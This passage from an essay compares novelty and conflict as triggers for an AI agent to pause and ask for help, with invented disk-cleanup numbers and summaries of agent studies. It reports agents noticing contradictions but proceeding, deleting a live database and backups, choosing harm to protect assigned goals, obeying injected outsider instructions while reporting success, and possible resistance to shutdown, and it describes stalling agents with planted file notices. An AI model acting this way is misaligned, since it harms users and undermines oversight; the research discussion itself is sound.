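| Harmless cache in a new format | Deletes | Pauses |
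| Archive in a new format, under the retention rule | Pauses | Pauses |

In these four cases the conflict trigger looks better, but only because the agent knows that the retention rule covers these files.

### Counting stops and harms

A hypothetical example shows how much depends on that knowledge. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions, of which 10 would cause harm. A novelty trigger stops 100 actions, including 4 of the harmful ones, while a conflict trigger stops 20, including 7 of the harmful ones. The last column instead assumes that the agent recognizes only two of the harmful actions as harmful and stops both.

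| | Novelty | Conflict | Conflict, only 2 harms recognized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 100 | 20 | 15 |
| Harms caught | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| Harms missed | 6 | 3 | 8 |
| Unnecessary stops | 96 | 13 | 13 |

In the first comparison, pausing at conflict is better in every respect. In the second, it still interrupts people less but misses two more harms than pausing at novelty. If each stop has a weight of 1 and each missed harm a weight of *L*, the totals are 100 + 6*L* for novelty and 15 + 8*L* for conflict. Novelty is the better trigger when *L* is above 42.5.

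The comparison therefore depends on how many of the harms the agent recognizes. A conflict trigger can't catch a harm the agent doesn't recognize, so the agent has to recognize at least five for this trigger to beat the novelty trigger's four. To recognize a harm, the agent has to know the retention rule, connect it with this particular backup and give enough weight to breaking it. If it fails at any of these, it will see the backup as ordinary clutter.

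The count also assumes that the person spots the harm every time the agent stops, which is optimistic when 96 of 100 questions are unnecessary. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure from the AI company Anthropic that users of its programming agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of permission prompts. Most of those requests may have been fine, but Anthropic introduced a more automatic mode partly because of approval fatigue. If tired reviewers overlook half of the harms, the novelty trigger prevents only two, no more than the conflict trigger in the last column.

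### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

Machine-learning research offers a stronger formal case for pausing at novelty than the disk example suggests. An agent that learns by trial and error has to make a mistake before it can learn from it, which is unacceptable if the mistake is irreparable. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) looked for conditions that would guarantee that an agent avoids such mistakes if it can ask a supervisor for help.

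*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) describes an agent that asks a mentor for help whenever a situation is unlike anything in its experience. The mentor steers it away from bad actions, so it doesn't have to try them. Under standard assumptions about this kind of learning, the agent performs nearly as well as the mentor, even when some mistakes can't be undone, and it needs less help over time.

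The agent can rely on the mentor to recognize harm, which is an advantage in the situation where the conflict trigger is weakest. But the approach depends on similar situations calling for similar actions, and the protected backup may differ from thousands of disposable ones only in its date. The backup would look familiar if the measure of similarity ignored dates, but if it counted every detail, every file would look new and the agent would ask about each one.

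The agent may also have to learn when to ask for help before an expert is available. Danesh, Trinh and colleagues set up a benchmark for this problem in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (2025), with simulated experts in a range of environments. An agent trains without experts, then has to decide in changed environments when to act alone and when to hand over control. Each request carries a penalty, so an agent can't do well by asking constantly.

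A fair comparison of pausing at conflict with pausing at novelty would need to report both how often the agent asks for clarification and how often it judges correctly whether to ask. *CLEAT* (2026) presents a method for training agents to ask for clarification and tests it on a mix of complete and incomplete instructions. The trained agent asked about 85.6% of the incomplete ones and judged correctly whether to ask in about 84% of all cases. Other methods that asked at similar rates differed substantially in how often they were right.

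### When language-model agents stop

Most current agents run on large language models, which normally have no separate detector for either novelty or conflict. Tests of these agents show what makes them stop, but don't directly compare novelty and conflict as triggers.

Ji and colleagues ran an experiment similar to the disk example. They gave programming agents 69 kinds of maintenance task, many of which involved deleting old files, branches or backups of earlier work, and worded each instruction in 32 ways. The versions differed in how clearly they stated the action and identified the target, and in whether a mistake would stay contained or spread irreversibly to shared systems. The software environment and the correct action stayed the same.

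| Change in the instruction | Effect on the agents |
|---|---|
| Target goes from unique to highly ambiguous | Acted in 59.5% of runs instead of 70.9%, and asked more often |
| Potential damage goes from contained to widespread | Acted in 64.0% of runs instead of 65.5% |

An ambiguous target made the agents somewhat more cautious, but not enough. When they acted anyway, they chose a wrong target in 75% of runs, compared with 10% when the instruction named the target exactly. Greater potential damage made almost no difference, which is a problem for a conflict trigger because its avoidance side should grow with the potential damage. Ji and colleagues suggest that a missing target gives the agent an obvious question to ask, whereas danger alone doesn't. However, the test compared only two levels of damage and changed only the wording of the instruction.

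The software around a model matters too, since a good trigger is of little use if the agent has no easy way to act on it. The same OpenAI model asked a question in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's programming tool, but in only 10.5% with an independent one. Ji and colleagues think the difference may depend on whether the tool offers the model an explicit way to ask.

In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on conflict more directly. They wrote two versions of each of 263 tasks, one that the agent should carry out and one with a single change that should make it refuse or ask. An agent passed a pair only if it got both versions right, so an agent that always stopped would score zero. The best model passed 59.5% of the pairs.

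Agents averaged 67% when they lacked a tool they needed, but 33% when their instructions contradicted each other and 28% when they found conflicting evidence. In the tasks with contradictory instructions, they completed the normal version 90% of the time but held back from the contradictory version only 41% of the time. The low scores therefore came from failing to stop, not from difficulty with the tasks.

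The models also held back no better on tasks that could change something than on tasks that required only a report (58.5% versus 61.8%). This fits Ji and colleagues' finding about potential damage. The newest models Liu and colleagues tested were from the generation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and later models may do better.

### Noticing a conflict and proceeding

An agent may fail to stop because it misses the conflict, or because it notices the conflict and carries on. Several experiments point to the second explanation. *ConInstruct* (2025) found that language models, particularly commercial ones, were good at detecting incompatible requirements in an instruction but usually didn't tell the user about them.

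*Silent Arbitration* (2026) measured this gap by giving models two incompatible personas. The models acknowledged a conflict in 72% of responses when asked directly whether both could be satisfied, but in only 22% during an ordinary task. In another 36% of the task responses, they mentioned some tension without saying that the instructions were incompatible, and in the remaining 42% they answered without mentioning any. A direct question might prompt a model to find a conflict, so the 72% doesn't prove that the models had noticed it during the task.

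Records of what agents did are more convincing on this point. In the tasks where the problem appeared only during the work, Liu and colleagues found that 74% of failures happened after the agent had already received the relevant information. Sometimes the agent mentioned the problem but continued, and sometimes it stopped too late. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. A trigger for pausing has to act before the step that can't be undone, so the agent must check the whole plan for conflict, not just the next action.

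Agents can also proceed when they have no usable goal. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) replaced the task description with a meaningless string partway through simulated household, science and shopping tasks. The models could either act or ask a question. In some responses, they acknowledged that the task was missing but chose an action anyway, apparently following cues from earlier events.

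In this experiment, no strong goal conflicted with avoiding harm, so a conflict trigger would probably not have fired. A novelty trigger might have stopped the agent, because a task with no readable instruction is unusual. But all these results also suggest that improving detection won't be enough. The signal has to control whether the agent can proceed, as hippocampal output does in McNaughton and Gray's theory.

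Without such control, an agent can resolve a conflict based on arbitrary features of the instructions. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, gave agents up to five incompatible instructions and varied only how they were delivered. When two conflicting instructions were in the same message, agents followed the first one 72% to 95% of the time, depending on the model and its settings. When they were in separate messages, agents followed the first only 23% to 63% of the time. Whether an agent deletes the protected backup might therefore depend on where its owner wrote the retention rule.

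### What developers tell agents to do

Developers' published rules treat conflict and uncertainty as reasons to stop, but they settle many conflicts without a pause. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, ranks instructions. A developer's instruction normally outranks a user's, and a later instruction replaces an earlier one of the same rank. If the developer wrote the retention rule and a user asks the agent to delete all backups, the agent doesn't need to deliberate and should keep the protected backup and tell the user it can't delete it.

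An agent can have a ranking of its principles, whereas Miller's rat has nothing to tell it whether food or shock should win. A pause therefore makes most sense for an agent when the ranking doesn't settle the matter. OpenAI wants models to lean toward asking before a high-stakes action if an instruction doesn't fit the user's apparent intent, if the user may have made a mistake, or if the source of the instruction is unclear. If two of the highest-ranking principles conflict, the model should do nothing by default.

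The same document gives an example much like the disk task, in which a user asks an assistant to unsubscribe from unread newsletters and delete old promotional emails. It recommends showing the user the list of newsletters first, and archiving the emails instead of deleting them. Archiving makes the question less urgent because the user can recover anything removed by mistake. For longer tasks, OpenAI wants the user and the model to agree in advance on acceptable side effects and on when the model must pause. It warns that too many confirmations may teach people to approve everything automatically.

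Anthropic's rules leave more to the model's judgment. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith say that Claude should ask when there is genuine ambiguity, but they also count unnecessary check-ins on simple tasks as a fault. They don't treat an unhelpful response as automatically safe, though they don't want Claude to take actions that could cause severe or irreversible harm, even when asked.

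Claude Code pauses before certain types of action, regardless of novelty or conflict. According to Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents*, it can read files without permission but by default must ask before it modifies code or systems. This default would stop the agent at the protected backup even if no one had told it about the retention rule. It would also stop the agent at every cache, so users can grant lasting permissions. Once a user has given lasting permission to delete files, however, the agent might delete the protected backup as well as the caches without asking.

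These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, which isn't always how the models behave. OpenAI acknowledges that its released models don't yet fully follow the *Model Spec*.

### How a conflict trigger fails

The biggest weakness of a conflict trigger is that it can't respond to a harm the agent doesn't represent. Ji and colleagues describe a 2026 incident at the company PocketOS, in which an agent reportedly working on a test version of a system deleted the live database and its backups. A conflict trigger could have prevented this only if the agent had recognized that the database was live and outside its task. A novelty trigger might have missed it too, since deleting a database in a test system can be routine.

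A strong enough goal can also override a harm that the agent recognizes. If the agent pauses only when benefit and harm are close in strength, as in the revised theory, a large enough increase in benefit will stop it from pausing. Suppose deleting the backup has a harm of 7.5 and a benefit of 8, so the agent pauses. If the server is about to crash, the benefit may rise to 20, and the agent deletes the backup without asking. The added pressure makes the agent less likely to ask, even though the harm is the same.

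*Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) tested models on conflicts of this kind, in which an assigned goal opposed one of 18 harms. The models were more likely to refuse when the conflicts were set in fictional scenarios, but more likely to choose harm when they had to answer with a tool call, a structured command to other software. Agents act through tool calls, so asking a model what it would do may make it seem more cautious than it is.

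Outsiders could stall an agent that pauses at conflict. Someone who can write to the disk might put a false notice in every folder saying that the files are evidence in a lawsuit, and each notice would conflict with the task. Askell and Carlsmith allow Claude to be less wary of unverified instructions if they ask for more caution. That is reasonable when caution does little harm, as when a message asks Claude not to swear, but less reasonable when the disk is nearly full and stopping will crash the server.

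Askell and Carlsmith also say that Claude should treat instructions in files as information, not commands. The agent could then consider who was able to write the notices and ask one question about all of them, instead of one per folder. An attacker could just as easily stall an agent that pauses at novelty by filling the disk with strange files, so this problem is a reason to check sources rather than to prefer novelty as the trigger.

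Current agents seem more prone to the opposite error, acting on an outsider's message when they shouldn't. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) examined what nine recent models did after reading an instruction from someone other than the user. The models followed it and reported success in anywhere from 29% of runs (GPT-6 Astra) to 72% (Gemini 3.8 Flash). No model stopped and explained why in more than 6% of runs. The agents had orders not to ask for confirmation, so the results don't show whether they would have asked if allowed. Ignoring the message and finishing the user's task was also correct, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 65% of runs.

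### How a novelty trigger fails

Novelty fades with repetition whether or not the agent has learned anything about harm. If the agent deletes one protected backup and nobody notices, the next one looks more familiar, so an agent that pauses only at novelty becomes less likely to stop with each mistake. Conflict doesn't have to fade. Rats that have long faced a signal for shock still press a lever for food less often while the signal is on, and an agent that still represents the retention rule should still stop at the hundredth backup.

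New situations are also common and mostly harmless. A software update might change the format of every cache overnight. The agent would then stop at all of them, although the risk had not changed. Its owner could tell it to ignore the new format, but if protected archives used the same format, that instruction would remove their only safeguard.

The best argument for pausing at novelty is still that people can't list every harm in advance. In the lava example, the robot's only possible sign of danger was that the ground was unfamiliar. For an agent that enters new environments knowing little about what people value there, the extra pauses may well be worthwhile.

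### Using novelty to estimate harm

An agent could use both novelty and conflict as signals without pausing at every new thing. Novelty would raise its estimate of the chance that an action is harmful, and the agent would pause only if this expected harm conflicted with the action's benefit. Novelty would then have much the same role as in the revised theory, where it inhibits behavior only by creating a conflict.

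In this invented example, each deletion has a benefit of 8. The agent pauses if the expected harm is between 6 and 10, and leaves the file alone if the harm is higher. For any file type it hasn't seen before, the agent adds 14 percentage points to the chance of harm.

| File | Known chance of harm | Added for novelty | Loss if harmful | Expected harm | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar cache | 1% | 0 | 50 | 0.5 | Deletes |
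| Familiar backup under the retention rule | 100% | 0 | 7.5 | 7.5 | Pauses |
| New file type, permanent deletion | 1% | 14% | 50 | 7.5 | Pauses |
| New file type, recoverable for 30 days | 1% | 14% | 2 | 0.3 | Deletes |

The files in the last two rows are equally unfamiliar, but the agent asks about only one of them. An agent that paused only at novelty would stop at both, and one that paused only at conflict would delete both. To decide to ask, the agent only needs to know that it understands the file poorly and can't undo the deletion, not what might be wrong with the file.

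An agent that stopped at either signal would catch more harms but interrupt people more often. If two of the harms in the earlier count set off both signals, it would catch 4 + 7 − 2 = 9 of the 10 harms, with up to 118 stops. The combined design would avoid many of those stops by ignoring novelty when little is at stake, but it might miss some of those harms if it underestimated the stakes.

The band between 6 and 10 still allows a strong goal to override the harm. Piatrashyn et al. (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, describe a rule that avoids this problem by comparing the agent with the person it could ask:

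defer if the agent's expected loss > the expert's expected loss + the cost of asking

Suppose the expected loss for the unfamiliar file that the agent would delete permanently is 7.5 if the agent decides and 0.5 if the owner decides, because the owner probably knows what the file is. Asking adds a loss of 2, which brings the total to 2.5, so the agent should ask. It should still ask if the benefit of freeing the space rises from 8 to 20, unless the loss from delay also becomes large. If the owner knows no more about the file than the agent does, asking has no advantage.

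This rule doesn't require benefit and harm to be closely matched, so it departs from the revised theory. It is the better rule for deciding when to ask if the agent can estimate all three quantities well. The agent might then use conflict as an easier first check to decide when to make the full comparison. Piatrashyn et al. also distinguish handing over a decision from asking for clarification, in which the agent keeps control. An agent should ask for clarification only when what it expects to learn is worth more than the interruption.

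The combined design still depends on a sensible allowance for novelty. An agent with too small an allowance won't pause for harms it doesn't recognize, but one with too large an allowance will leave every unfamiliar file alone, and the disk will stay full. The design also fails on harms that are familiar but unrecognized, because neither signal responds to them. The numbers here are invented, so they show only that the design could work. To test whether it does, researchers would have to give agents with each trigger the same tasks, including familiar harms, unfamiliar harms and harmless surprises, and count the harms and interruptions.

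### Whose harm counts?

Inhibition protects a rat from harm to itself, because evolution has made rats averse to pain and predators. A rat approaching food therefore already has a tendency to avoid danger. Deleting a backup doesn't hurt a software agent, so the agent will have no tendency to avoid the deletion unless a designer or training has supplied one.

Copying the animal version could be harmful. An agent whose avoidance side represented threats to itself might hesitate when a person asked it to shut down. OpenAI's *Model Spec* bars models from adopting self-preservation as a goal. The avoidance side should instead represent harm to people, including those who aren't giving the agent instructions, such as the customers whose records are in the backup.

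The agent should also represent the limits of its authority, which have no clear counterpart in the rat's alley. Even if a colleague's old files are useless and deleting them would harm nobody, the agent shouldn't delete them if its permission covers only the user's own folder. If the agent merely weighed that limit against its goals, a sufficiently valuable goal could outweigh the limit. If the limit is clear, the agent should leave the files alone however much space they take up, and if it is unclear, the agent should ask someone with the authority to decide.
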